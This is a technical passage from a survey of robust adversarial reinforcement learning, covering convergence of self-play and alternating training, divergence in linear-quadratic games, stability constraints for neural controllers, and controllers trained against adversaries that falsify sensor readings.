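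Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, give the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play converges to a regularised equilibrium in zero-sum games with hidden information, where the players need not see the state. The proof guarantees that some policy during training, called the *best iterate*, is close to that equilibrium, but it need not be the last one. A designer still has to find the good policy among those saved, for instance by training a new adversary against each.

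### A slow controller and a fast adversary

The learners can also move at different speeds. Daskalakis and colleagues let one player take much smaller steps than the other. The fast player then stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect learns against an opponent that always exploits its current weakness. For robust control, the controller should be the slow player.

In the report game, if the controller's step size is a hundredth of the adversary's, the adversary still swings between always lying and always telling the truth, but p ends up staying within about 0.05 of 1/2. With equal step sizes, p would swing across its whole range.

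The theorem has the same one-sided form. If one picks a policy of the slow player at random from the whole training run, its worst-case return is on average within ε of the best possible. The theorem guarantees nothing about the fast player or about the last iterate. It assumes that both players see the state and that each policy is a table of probabilities with a little random exploration added. The step sizes in the proof are proportional to ε^10.5 for the slow player and ε^6 for the fast one. For ε = 0.1, leaving constants aside, the controller, as the slow player, would take steps about 30,000 times smaller than the adversary's. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents, so a less extreme ratio may well be enough.

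Tessler and colleagues' experiment with extra adversary updates suggests the opposite, but it does not contradict the theorem because it changed the number of updates, not the step sizes. The proof allows a vast number of tiny steps, so it does not show that an untrained agent would learn in a practical amount of time against such a strong adversary.

### What neural networks change

In the report game, each player's reward is a straight-line function of its own variable, p or q, when the opponent's is fixed. More generally, max-min equals min-max when the reward is concave in the controller's variables (no dips between two points) and convex in the adversary's (no humps), provided that the variables range over closed, bounded intervals. A network's reward as a function of its weights has neither property, so three things can go wrong.

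Averaging the weights of policies can fail because the result is not the same as an average of the policies. For example, in a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same output, but their average, (0, 0), always gives zero.

The game may also have no equilibrium. Suppose the controller chooses a number θ between −1 and 1, the adversary chooses ω in the same range, and the controller earns (θ − ω)². If the controller commits first, the adversary copies its number, and the controller gets 0. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is 0, and the controller gets 1 by choosing 1 or −1. Since the max-min value (0) and the min-max value (1) differ, no single pair of numbers is an equilibrium. An equilibrium exists only if the players can choose their numbers at random.

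And training can stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, use the reward

θ²ω² − θω,

where the controller sets θ and the adversary sets ω, each between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is θ = ω = 0, but both slopes are also zero wherever θω = 1/2. At θ = 1 and ω = 1/2, for instance, the reward is −1/4. The adversary is making its best possible reply there. The controller is making its worst: it would get 0 by moving to θ = 0 and 2 by moving to θ = −2. It stays because the reward is flat at the bottom of a valley. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient steps, in the limit of very small step sizes, end at such a point whenever θω starts above 1/2. The extragradient method has the same limit, so it gets stuck as well. Looking ahead cures circling in the report game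 but doesn't get learners out of a valley.

The proposed remedy is to search for a distribution over network weights instead of a single setting. The method uses Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step so that the weights keep moving but spend more time where the reward is good for that player. Each player takes several noisy steps while the opponent's weights stay fixed, and running averages of the weights smooth the result. In the example, the noise moves the players off the curve θω = 1/2 and, on average, closer to the equilibrium. The proof covers only the expected movement over two updates and does not establish that the method finds an equilibrium in larger problems.

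Kamalaruban and colleagues also tested the method on MuJoCo robots, using the blended-action adversary of Tessler and colleagues at a weight of 0.1. Both players see the state. They report that the method consistently outperformed existing ones under changed test conditions, and that it handled the inverted pendulum, where earlier methods had failed. In another experiment, they removed the adversary and used the noisy updates for ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting controllers were at least as robust as those trained against an adversary with ordinary optimisation. The noise may therefore help by making the controller explore or by leading it to less fragile policies, even if it doesn't bring the two learners closer to an equilibrium.

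*Competitive gradient descent* instead accounts for the opponent's reaction at every step. The players solve a small approximate game around their current point and take its equilibrium moves. In the report game, each player steps along the slope at the point where both will end up, and the distance shrinks by 1.9% per step, as with the extragradient method. *Competitive Mirror Descent* (2020) extends this to variables with limits, such as probabilities or bounded forces, by adapting the step to the shape of the permitted set. Yu and colleagues applied the method to robust reinforcement learning in 2021. It is a general optimisation method that makes no assumption about who sees the state, but the players have to share information during training because each step depends on how one player's change affects the other's slope. It makes no move where both slopes are zero, so it would stay at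 θ = 1 and ω = 1/2 too.

### Plain policy gradients in games with hidden information

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that ordinary policy-gradient training had a bad reputation in games with hidden information mainly because researchers had tuned it poorly. They started from *magnetic mirror descent*, a method that had done well in such games. Each update maximises the expected return while keeping the policy close to a reference, such as the uniformly random policy, and limiting the size of the change. Rudolph and colleagues point out that standard algorithms such as PPO and RARL's TRPO do much the same. Keeping the policy close to a uniform reference works like an entropy bonus.

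They tested this on five games, each small enough to calculate exploitability exactly but with millions of distinct situations in which a player may have to choose. One was a version of liar's dice, and the other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see their opponent's moves. They compared PPO and two similar methods with four more specialised ones, including methods that repeatedly train best responses to past policies. For each game and algorithm, they tried 50 configurations with three random seeds each, then retrained the five best configurations with ten new seeds each. This came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

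PPO and the two similar methods had the lowest exploitability overall, and the specialised methods at best matched them in some games. This doesn't refute the theory of cycling. Magnetic mirror descent had worked best with a larger entropy bonus than a single learner usually uses, and Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may never have tried such settings. The report game similarly has a threshold below which the bonus is too weak to stop the spiral.

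The result may not generalise, because four of the five games resemble each other and the comparison includes only one version of each family of specialised methods, though dozens exist. Other settings could also change the ranking, as could longer training, since all the algorithms were still improving at 10 million steps in preliminary experiments.

Later work used similar methods in larger games. In 2025, Sokota and colleagues reached superhuman play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, by training one learner with a regularised policy gradient. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO with an entropy bonus in a real-time strategy game where players see only the area around their own territory. The agent always trained against its current self, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.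 A running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the last iterate. This average favours recent versions of the network, which probably differ too little for averaging to fail as it did in the tiny network above.

Wins against people are weaker evidence than low exploitability, however, as the AlphaZero-type agent that Timbers and colleagues exploited shows.

### Whether this carries over to control

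*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test in a control-like task. They took small card games with hidden information and replaced every decision with a navigation task, in which a player walks to a particular place on a grid to make its move. They could still calculate exploitability exactly by translating the learned behaviour back into the original card game.

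The long walks made it hard for regularised PPO to discover the moves that mattered. Starting some episodes from the middle of recorded games let it reach low exploitability in much harder versions with the same computation. But this can distort the solution, because the starting point affects what a player should believe about the hidden information. If the recordings contain mostly games in which the opponent held a strong card, the player learns to expect strong cards. Lanier and colleagues largely corrected this by giving the network an input that showed which kind of start it was playing from. A controller with falsified sensors would face the same problem if its training episodes began in states that are rare in use.

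For robots with continuous joint torques, which are far more complex than a grid, the most direct evidence on entropy comes from Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*. They trained controllers on simulated walking and navigation tasks against an adversary with an entropy bonus. The bonus starts so high that the adversary acts almost at random, and it falls towards zero as the controller improves. The controllers performed better and were more robust than those from RARL and several later methods. Both players see the state, however, and the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus helped by steadying the two learners or just by giving the controller a weak opponent at first. By the end of training the bonus is almost gone, so the pull that stops the spiral in the report game is almost gone too.

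Rudolph and colleagues studied hidden information and measured exploitability exactly, but not on control tasks, while Reddi and colleagues and Kamalaruban and colleagues studied control tasks without hidden information. The case for using strongly regularised policy gradients against a sensor adversary therefore rests on combining these results. A direct test would train such a controller with several strengths of entropy bonus, save its policy at regular intervals, and train new adversaries against each saved version. If the controller is circling, its worst-case return will rise and fall from one version to the next instead of levelling off.

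## Why training can diverge even for a linear system

In the report game, the learners' probabilities can cycle forever, but they always stay between 0 and 1. The state of a physical system has no such limits. Under a bad controller, an error can grow at every step, making the total cost infinite, so training can't continue. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) shows that RARL's alternating training can cause this even in a linear system, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control and the disturbance.

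Linear systems make a good test because one can calculate the equilibrium exactly and compare it with the result of training. Learning in linear systems is also well behaved when there is no adversary. Pang and Jiang prove in *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Case Study in Linear Quadratic Regulation* that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating and improving a controller, tolerates small errors in these steps.

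### The linear-quadratic game

Zhang, Hu and Başar study a game in which the state changes according to x′ = Ax + Bu + Cw, where u is the controller's action, w is the adversary's disturbance, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. The cost of each step rises with the squares of the state and the action and falls with the square of the disturbance. The controller minimises the total cost over an endless run, and the adversary maximises it. Both players see the state. Under standard assumptions, each player's equilibrium policy multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, its *gain*, so training only has to find these two matrices.

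The smallest such game has a single number as its state:

x′ = x + u + w, with a cost of x² + u² − κ²w² per step.

This κ is the number from H∞ control. The controller uses u = −kx, where k is the gain. Without a disturbance, each step multiplies the state by 1 − k, so the state converges to zero for any k between 0 and 2.

Let κ = 3, so that the adversary's penalty for a disturbance w is 9w², and suppose that it sets w = 1 at every step. The state settles at x = 1/k, where the control cancels the disturbance. With k = 0.5, this gives x = 2 and u = −1. The controller's penalty is then 4 + 1 = 5 per step and the adversary's is 9, so the adversary doesn't benefit from this disturbance. With k = 0.1, the state settles at x = 10, and the controller's penalty rises to 100 + 1 = 101 per step while the adversary's stays at 9. The adversary then gains 92 per step for as long as it continues, so its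 total gain has no upper limit and it has no best response.

A constant push does the most damage when k is at most 1. With a larger k the controller overcorrects, and a push that changes direction at every step is worse. In both cases, the adversary's best response is finite only if

√(1 + k²) / (1 − |1 − k|) < κ.

The left side is the H∞ norm of the controlled system, with the state and the control together counted as the error. The norm is about 2.24 for k = 0.5 and about 10 for k = 0.1. With κ = 3, gains between about 0.35 and 1.42 pass the test, which is only slightly more than half the gains that stabilise the undisturbed system.

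For a gain that passes, a short calculation gives the adversary's best response. Suppose the worst total cost from state x is Px². With k = 0.5, the adversary chooses w to maximise P(0.5x + w)² − 9w². If P is below 9, the best choice is w = 0.5Px/(9 − P). Putting this back into the total cost gives the Riccati equation of the problem,

P² − 8P + 11.25 = 0.

The smaller solution, P ≈ 1.82, is the right one, and the adversary's best response is w ≈ 0.127x. With k = 0.1, the equation becomes P² − 2.72P + 9.09 = 0, which has no real solution.

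At the equilibrium, the controller's gain is about 0.673 and the adversary plays w ≈ 0.075x. Without an adversary, the best gain would be 0.618.

### A bad start and a bad schedule

Zhang, Hu and Başar demonstrate both kinds of failure on the system x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w, with a cost of x² + u² − 1.44²w² per step. When u and w are zero, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. The equilibrium controller is u ≈ 5.50x.

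In the first example, training starts from the controller u = 4.6x, which reduces an undisturbed state to 0.63 of its size at each time step. The adversary starts from zero and trains while the controller stays fixed. The adversary's disturbance grows until the system is unstable, even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰. This happens because the H∞ norm for this controller is about 1.91, above the limit of 1.44, so the adversary's first phase has no solution.

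The second example starts from u = 6.6x, which has a norm of about 1.37 and passes. Each player makes 100 updates before the other takes over, which is enough for the adversary to reach its best response, w ≈ 2.56x. The controller then trains against this frozen adversary, and this time the controller's updates destabilise the system, again no matter how small the steps are.

Training can diverge because of the penalty on disturbances. The game is zero-sum, so any penalty on the adversary lowers the objective that the controller minimizes by the same amount. An adversary that plays w = 2.56x incurs a penalty of about 13.6x² per step, whereas the state itself adds only x² to the controller's objective. The controller therefore benefits from a large state. It weakens its control until the state hardly decays, and its objective, summed over all steps, falls towards minus infinity.

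The one-number game with κ = 3 shows the same failure at k = 1.4. The adversary's best response is w ≈ −0.357x, for which it pays about 1.15x² per step. The controller then lowers its gain past zero to −0.357, where the state stops shrinking and each step brings a small profit. If both players always train to an exact best response, the outcome depends on the controller's first gain:

| First gain k | Undisturbed state multiplied by | H∞ norm (limit 3) | Result |
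|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10.05 | The adversary's first phase has no solution |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.24 | The gain goes to 0.70, then 0.67, and converges |
| 1.4 | −0.4 | 2.87 | The controller's first phase has no solution |

All three gains stabilise the undisturbed system, so a designer who tested them without an adversary would see nothing wrong.

Pinto and colleagues' version of RARL has a hard limit on forces and no penalty, which changes both failures. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary with a fixed budget for its average squared disturbance. It searches for the penalty at which the adversary uses exactly its budget. This method gives a finite worst-case cost for any controller that stabilises the undisturbed system. In the one-number game, a budget of 1 per step lets the adversary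 cause a cost of 101 per step at k = 0.1 and 5 at k = 0.5. The first failure becomes a very high cost instead of an infinite one. The second disappears because the controller no longer gains from the adversary's penalty.

For a walking robot, however, even a limited force can be too strong to learn against, as Pinto and colleagues warned.

### One controller step for each full adversary phase

Zhang, Hu and Başar propose a double-loop scheme. In the inner loop, the controller stays fixed while the adversary trains from zero until it reaches its best response. In the outer loop, the controller takes one small step, and then the adversary trains again. Both players use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how much the state varies in each direction.

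They prove that if the first controller passes the H∞ test and the controller's steps are small enough, every later controller passes too, and the gains converge to the equilibrium. The guaranteed convergence is slow at first, with an error proportional to 1/N after N controller steps, but faster near the equilibrium. The proof assumes exact gradients.

In the one-number game, the scheme also works when it starts from k = 1.4, where full best responses fail. With the largest constant step that the theorem allows, the gain moves to 0.89, 0.82 and 0.77, then towards 0.673. The controller never trains for long against an outdated adversary, so it cannot exploit the penalty.

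Because full inner loops take a lot of computation, Zhang, Hu and Başar also simulated schedules that need less. From a start that passed the test, alternating single updates of the controller and adversary worked well, as did simultaneous updates with the same step size. But some schedules with several adversary updates per controller update failed even from such a start, while other schedules occasionally succeeded from a start that did not pass. The researchers have no proof that any of these variants works, and they leave open what starting condition each would need.

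*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports cases where alternating updates diverge even with infinitesimal steps, and where training diverges when the adversary learns much faster than the controller. The guarantee that Daskalakis and colleagues proved for a slow player and a fast one therefore does not extend to linear systems. Their proof requires the slope of the reward to change at a limited rate, which is true for tables of probabilities but not for linear systems, where states and actions are unbounded.

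### Finding a robust start and staying robust

The double-loop theorem assumes that the initial controller is already robust to some degree. Whether ordinary training produces such a controller depends on κ. In the one-number game, the controller that is optimal without an adversary has a norm of about 1.90, so it is a valid starting point for κ = 3 but not for κ = 1.5.

When the first controller fails the test, Zhang, Hu and Başar suggest lowering its H∞ norm directly. Their method changes each entry of the gain slightly in both directions, compares the resulting norms, and moves the gain toward lower ones. Starting from the failed controller u = 4.6x, they found one that passed, and training with one update for each player then converged to the equilibrium. The method needs a way to calculate the norm from a model or estimate it from data, and they don't prove that it always succeeds.

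A learner can also lose its robustness later. In ordinary linear-quadratic control, the cost goes to infinity as the controller approaches instability, so a learner that keeps lowering its cost stays stable. The worst-case cost in the game instead jumps from a finite value to infinity. In the one-number game, it is about 3.2x² just above k = 0.354 and infinite just below. A poorly chosen step could therefore take the learner from a moderate cost straight into the region where the adversary's problem has no solution.

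Zhang, Zhang and colleagues address this for learners that don't know the system's equations. Their algorithm adds small random changes to the controller's gain, runs the system, and estimates the natural gradient from the resulting costs. The adversary learns its response in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a controller that starts robust stays robust throughout training. The natural gradient makes this possible because a step along it lowers the worst-case cost from every starting state, whereas an ordinary gradient step may lower only the average.

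The number of runs this takes grows with the fifth power of the required accuracy, compared with the square for ordinary linear-quadratic control. A tenfold gain in accuracy would take about 100,000 times as many runs, instead of 100 times. This count leaves out the approximation of the adversary's best response that each run also needs. The proof covers only episodes of fixed length in which both players see the full state.

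In tests with exact gradients, the researchers compared two starting controllers for a system with three state variables. They used natural-gradient steps about 12 times smaller for the controller closer to the edge of the robust region than for the other.

Robust controllers have worse nominal performance, and the loss grows as κ falls. In the one-number game with random noise and no adversary, the equilibrium controller for κ = 3 performs only about 0.5% worse than the best ordinary controller. For κ = 1.5, close to the lowest value that any controller can meet, it performs 16% worse. Lee and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to 1/κ⁴, with a smaller bound for systems that are easy to steer in every direction.

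### Stability constraints for neural networks

A reviewer of Zhang, Hu and Başar's NeurIPS paper objected that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. Two other groups have tried to guarantee stability with neural-network controllers.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. Such an adversary can destabilise the system, bias the training data, and leave the controller less robust than before. They therefore add a constraint to keep the system stable during training.

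A dissipation inequality works like an energy budget. It requires some stored quantity V to grow by no more than the disturbance pays for:

V(x′) − V(x) ≤ κ²w² − (x² + u²).

If V is never negative and starts at zero, summing the inequality over a run gives the H∞ bound. In the one-number game with k = 0.5, V = 1.82x² satisfies the inequality for every possible disturbance. For a nonlinear robot, we can't find V by solving a Riccati equation, and a constraint that holds on the states seen in training may not hold elsewhere.

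*Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) builds stability into the controller. The method assumes a linear model with a known bound on the disturbance, which can include the model's errors. It uses these to calculate a robust linear controller and a function V that measures the distance from the target state. At each moment, some actions make V shrink at a set rate even under the worst disturbance allowed. If the network proposes any other action, the controller replaces it with the nearest action that meets this condition. There is always at least one, because the linear controller's action meets it. The network can train with this correction in place, so the system is stable from the first episode.

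They compared such controllers with RARL and other methods on a drone moving in a vertical plane, a pole on a cart, a small electricity grid, and two randomly generated systems. The table gives the average loss under ordinary conditions, then the loss under a disturbance that they optimised against each controller within the allowed bounds. The PPO entries use the same learning algorithm with and without the correction.

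| System | Plain PPO | Robust linear controller | RARL | PPO with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random system 1 | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1009 | 27 / unstable | 33 / 2321 |
| Random system 2 | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1900 | 147 / unstable | 80 / 1669 |
| Cart and pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Drone | 7.7 / 137.6 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Electricity grid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

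RARL became unstable under allowed disturbances on both random systems, and it often destabilised during training. The corrected controllers stayed stable on every system. But RARL's final controllers also stayed stable on the other three systems, and on the grid RARL's loss under attack was about a quarter of the corrected controller's. The correction ensures that the state returns to its target, but it doesn't minimise the loss on the way there. On the first random system and the grid, the plain robust linear controller had a lower loss under attack than the corrected network.

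### When the controller doesn't see the state

All these guarantees assume that the controller sees the true state. The H∞ test for the one-number game also assumes that the adversary applies a force. If it falsifies the reading instead, so that the controller receives x + v, the control becomes −k(x + v) and the state changes according to

x′ = (1 − k)x − kv.

The immediate effect of a force doesn't depend on the gain k, but the effect of a false reading is proportional to it. In the earlier example, raising k from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the controller robust to forces but also makes it react five times as strongly to a false reading. A controller that passes the test for forces may therefore be a poor starting point for training against a sensor adversary.

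Recent work has relaxed these assumptions one at a time. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) does not assume a known model. Its algorithm estimates the dynamics while the system runs and accepts only estimates for which the game has a solution, which avoids the situation at k = 0.1. The system must still keep moving in enough different ways for the algorithm to estimate its dynamics, and the paper leaves partly observed games to future work.

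*Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) proves that a policy gradient can find a stabilising controller for an unknown linear system from partial measurements, in a setting with no adversary. These controllers are memoryless, and the paper leaves noisy measurements and controllers with memory to later research. A controller whose sensors are falsified would have to handle measurement errors and would probably benefit from memory.

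*Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2025) comes closest to the sensor problem. In its linear-quadratic game, the two players have partial and different information, so each has to estimate the state from its own observations. A best response must also account for the opponent's estimate, the next must account for an estimate of that estimate, and so on, so the controllers' memory grows with every round. In extensive numerical experiments, the value of the game still settled after a few rounds. The higher-order estimates became increasingly hard for either player to influence or observe, so controllers with limited memory came close to an equilibrium. This suggests that a sensor adversary need not force the controller to track an ever-longer chain of estimates. However, the evidence for convergence is numerical, and the players calculate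 their best responses from a known linear model instead of learning them from experience.

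## The adversary moves to the sensors, 2018 to 2021

A false reading does harm only through the action it causes, so a designer can either retrain the controller or leave it unchanged and filter the sensor readings before they reach it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Gupta and Yang, 2018) uses a filter. One of its motivating cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice in its airspeed sensors produced inconsistent readings and the pilots put the aircraft into a deep stall.

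### A filter trained against false readings

In control engineering, an *observer* is a filter that estimates the state from measurements. In Gupta and Yang's game, the adversary takes the true state and outputs a false one. The observer receives only the false state and passes its estimate to a controller. Together, the observer and controller form the protagonist, but the controller is fixed and only the observer learns. The game is zero-sum, and the observer receives the system's reward.

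The observer has a chance because the measurements are partly redundant. In the experiment, which uses a pendulum on a cart, the five measurements are the cart's position and speed, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and how fast that angle changes. The squares of an angle's sine and cosine always add up to 1. If the adversary alters only the sine, the sum is no longer 1, and the observer can look for a nearby pair that fits. Gupta and Yang let the observer learn from experience which combinations of measurements are possible, without giving it this equation.

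Their adversary could shift the sine by at most 2, 4 or 8 times its standard deviation in undisturbed runs, or about 0.9, 1.8 or 3.6 degrees when the pole was near upright. An episode ended after 1,000 steps or when the pole tilted too far, and the highest possible return was 80. The researchers first trained an adversary with the smallest limit and no observer to counter it. It achieved little for about 1,900 episodes, and then its results improved sharply.

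They then trained both players with TRPO, either in alternating blocks of 15,000 steps or simultaneously, with five trials for each limit. When the limit was small, the observer usually undid the corruption and the return came close to 80, but the method failed when the limit was large.

Gupta and Yang don't explain the failure, but incomplete redundancy may contribute to it. The cosine shows how far the pole leans but not in which direction. Suppose the true sine is 0.01 and the adversary reports 0.02. The observer can infer from the cosine that the true value is either 0.01 or −0.01. With the smallest limit, about 0.016, only 0.01 is possible. With the largest, about 0.063, both are possible, and they require opposite pushes. The observer acts on the current reading alone, so it can't use earlier readings to choose between them.

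Gupta and Yang also prove that if neural networks can match any strategy to within ε of its return, then for every equilibrium of the game there is a pair of networks within 3ε of an equilibrium. (The printed inequalities reverse the players' roles, but the proof works once the signs are corrected.) The theorem doesn't show that training finds this pair, and they warn that it may not. They call their procedure fictitious play, which normally means responding to the average of an opponent's past behaviour, but each player trains against the opponent's latest version, as in RARL. The training logs contain abrupt jumps, which Gupta and Yang attribute to one player finding a strong response to the other.

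### The state-adversarial model

The SA-MDP, which Zhang and colleagues defined in 2020, covers the more general case in which the controller itself learns. Each step goes as follows:

1. The system is in the true state s.
2. The adversary sees s and picks a reading ŝ from the perturbation set B(s).
3. The controller sees ŝ and draws an action a with probability π(a|ŝ).
4. The system moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the controller receives its reward.

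The false reading enters only at the third step, while RARL's adversary applies its force at the fourth. RARL's controller observes the resulting state, so it can correct its course after a push. A controller with falsified sensors may not detect that it has gone off course.

In the model, the adversary always gives the same false reading in the same true state. In the robot experiments, B(s) contains every reading whose normalised values are each within ε of their true values.

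For a frozen controller, the return against the worst adversary satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The false reading ŝ determines the probability of each action, and the true state s determines the action's outcome. The adversary picks the reading that minimizes the sum of immediate reward and discounted future value.

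For example, suppose a truck earns 1 for every step it drives along a road. When its position sensor shows an exit, the controller turns off, which earns 2 once. If there is no exit at that point, the truck ends up in a ditch and earns nothing more. On the open road, the adversary may report "road" or "exit". With γ = 0.9, a true report is worth 1 + 0.9V to the controller and a false one is worth 2, so

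V = min(1 + 0.9V, 2) = 2.

An adversary that minimized only the next reward would report the true state, because the truth leads to a reward of 1 and a false reading to a reward of 2, and the truck would collect a return of 10. The strongest adversary accepts the higher reward now to end all later ones. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that several common attack methods can miss the strongest adversary in this way because they choose each false reading without planning ahead.

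One can solve the equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly substituting the latest estimate into the right-hand side. Starting from V = 0, the truck's value goes to 1, then 1.9, then 2, and stays there. Zhang and colleagues prove that this method always converges to the worst-case return, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The calculation assumes a frozen controller and known transition probabilities. It doesn't show whether one controller can be best in every state when the adversary adapts to it.

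### An ordinary problem for the adversary

A walking robot has too many states for such a calculation, but an adversary can learn to attack a frozen controller by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues prove that it faces an ordinary MDP with these parts:

| Part of the MDP | For the adversary |
|---|---|
| State | The true state s |
| Action | The false reading ŝ |
| Reward | The negative of the controller's reward |
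| Transition | The frozen controller acts on ŝ, then the system moves on from s |

Because the adversary sees the true state, it has all the information relevant to its decision, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. An optimal policy in this MDP is the worst adversary for the controller. By a general property of MDPs, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, like the adversary in the report game that always lies to a trusting controller.

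The proof keeps the adversary within B(s) by heavily penalizing every reading outside it. In practice, the adversary's network outputs a shift, and the program clips the shifted reading to the permitted range. Training the adversary requires running the controller, but not access to its network.

The proof requires a memoryless controller. If the controller remembers earlier readings, the true state alone does not determine how it will react to a new reading. The adversary's problem is then an ordinary MDP only if the MDP's state includes the controller's memory.

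If the adversary is frozen instead, the controller has a harder problem, a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), because it sees only false readings. The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on the history of observations and actions. With a sensor adversary, only the adversary faces an ordinary MDP when its opponent is frozen, whereas in RARL both players do.

### Alternating training with learned adversaries

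In their 2020 experiments, before they trained an adversary alongside the controller, Zhang and colleagues tried the simpler approach of exposing the controller to calculated attacks during training. The results were poor. On Hopper, an ordinary PPO controller earned a reward of about 3,168 without any attack, while one trained with attacks on half of its steps earned 174 and one trained with attacks on every step earned 6. The attack searched for readings to which the controller's value network assigned a low value. The researchers point out that this value describes how bad it would be to be in the state ŝ that the reading shows. The harm comes from taking the resulting action in the true state s, so a reading can have a low value without causing a harmful action.

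Four members of the group then replaced the calculated attack with a learned adversary. They call their method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The controller and the adversary take turns training, as in RARL, using PPO. The controller learns from the false readings it receives, and the adversary learns from the true states and the shifts it makes to the readings.

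Each player makes one update before the roles swap. Zhang and colleagues kept this ratio in all experiments and did not tune it. They also tried training the controller from the true states, which a simulator can supply, but it performed worse.

### Why the controller received a memory

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why false sensor readings can defeat a controller. Its neural network may react strongly to a tiny change in input, or the policy itself may work poorly with untrustworthy sensors, no matter how accurately the network represents it.

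They demonstrate the second with a small grid that contains a target and several traps. The controller's policy is an exact table, so no network can cause errors, and it reaches the target easily when the readings are true. The adversary may report any of the four neighbouring cells instead of the true one, which is enough to send the controller into a trap repeatedly.

When the adversary is fixed, the grid becomes a POMDP small enough for an existing planning program to handle. The program found a controller with eight internal memory states that almost eliminated the adversary's effect. However, this controller was computed against one adversary, and a new adversary trained against it might do more damage.

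Such planning programs can't handle the simulated robots, so Zhang and colleagues gave the controller a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM carries internal numbers from one step to the next and can learn to store information about earlier readings in them. They trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps. They later tested these controllers against adversaries that also had an LSTM.

### Results with and without memory

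The experiments used four walking robots. The state has 11 numbers for Hopper, 17 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 for Ant, a four-legged robot. The table lists the largest permitted shift ε in each number, the nominal return, and the return under the strongest attack.

| Task | ε | PPO, no memory | PPO, LSTM | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 / 636 | 3060 / 784 | 2559 / 976 | 3487 / 1224 |
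| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 / 1086 | 2785 / 1259 | 3138 / 2213 | 3920 / 3219 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 / −660 | 5609 / −886 | 5417 / 2170 | 5766 / 2485 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 / −872 | 5696 / −513 | 4894 / 33 | 5612 / 716 |

The negative returns occur because the adversary made the robot walk in the wrong direction. Earlier attacks had only made it stop.

For controllers trained without an adversary, adding memory with an LSTM slightly improved the return under attack on three tasks and reduced it on HalfCheetah. For controllers trained with ATLA, the LSTM improved the worst-case return on all four tasks, by 45% on Walker2d but only 15% on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah gain is small compared with the variation between episodes, whose standard deviation was about 2,100 for the controller without memory.

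The LSTM also raised ATLA's nominal return on every task, including by 36% on Hopper. Part of the LSTM's benefit may therefore come from learning the task better rather than from comparing readings over time to infer the true state despite the adversary. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Zhang and colleagues took more care over evaluation than many earlier experiments. For each method and task, they trained 21 controllers, ranked them by their returns under four simpler attacks, and reported the median one. They then attacked this controller in six ways. For one of these attacks, they trained 100 to 200 new adversaries with different settings and counted only the most damaging.

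Even so, the search did not always find the worst adversary. On Walker2d, the ATLA controller with an LSTM earned 3,463 against the strongest learned adversary but only 3,219 against a simpler attack that looks for readings that cause low-value actions. The returns in the table are therefore upper limits on what the controllers can guarantee.

Training against an adversary took longer, with ATLA running for 5 million steps on the first three tasks and ordinary PPO for 2 million. Zhang and colleagues report that longer training doesn't help PPO under strong attacks. The ATLA controllers sometimes also needed a larger entropy bonus, which the researchers attribute to the need for more exploration. In the report game, such a bonus also stops the two learners from circling.

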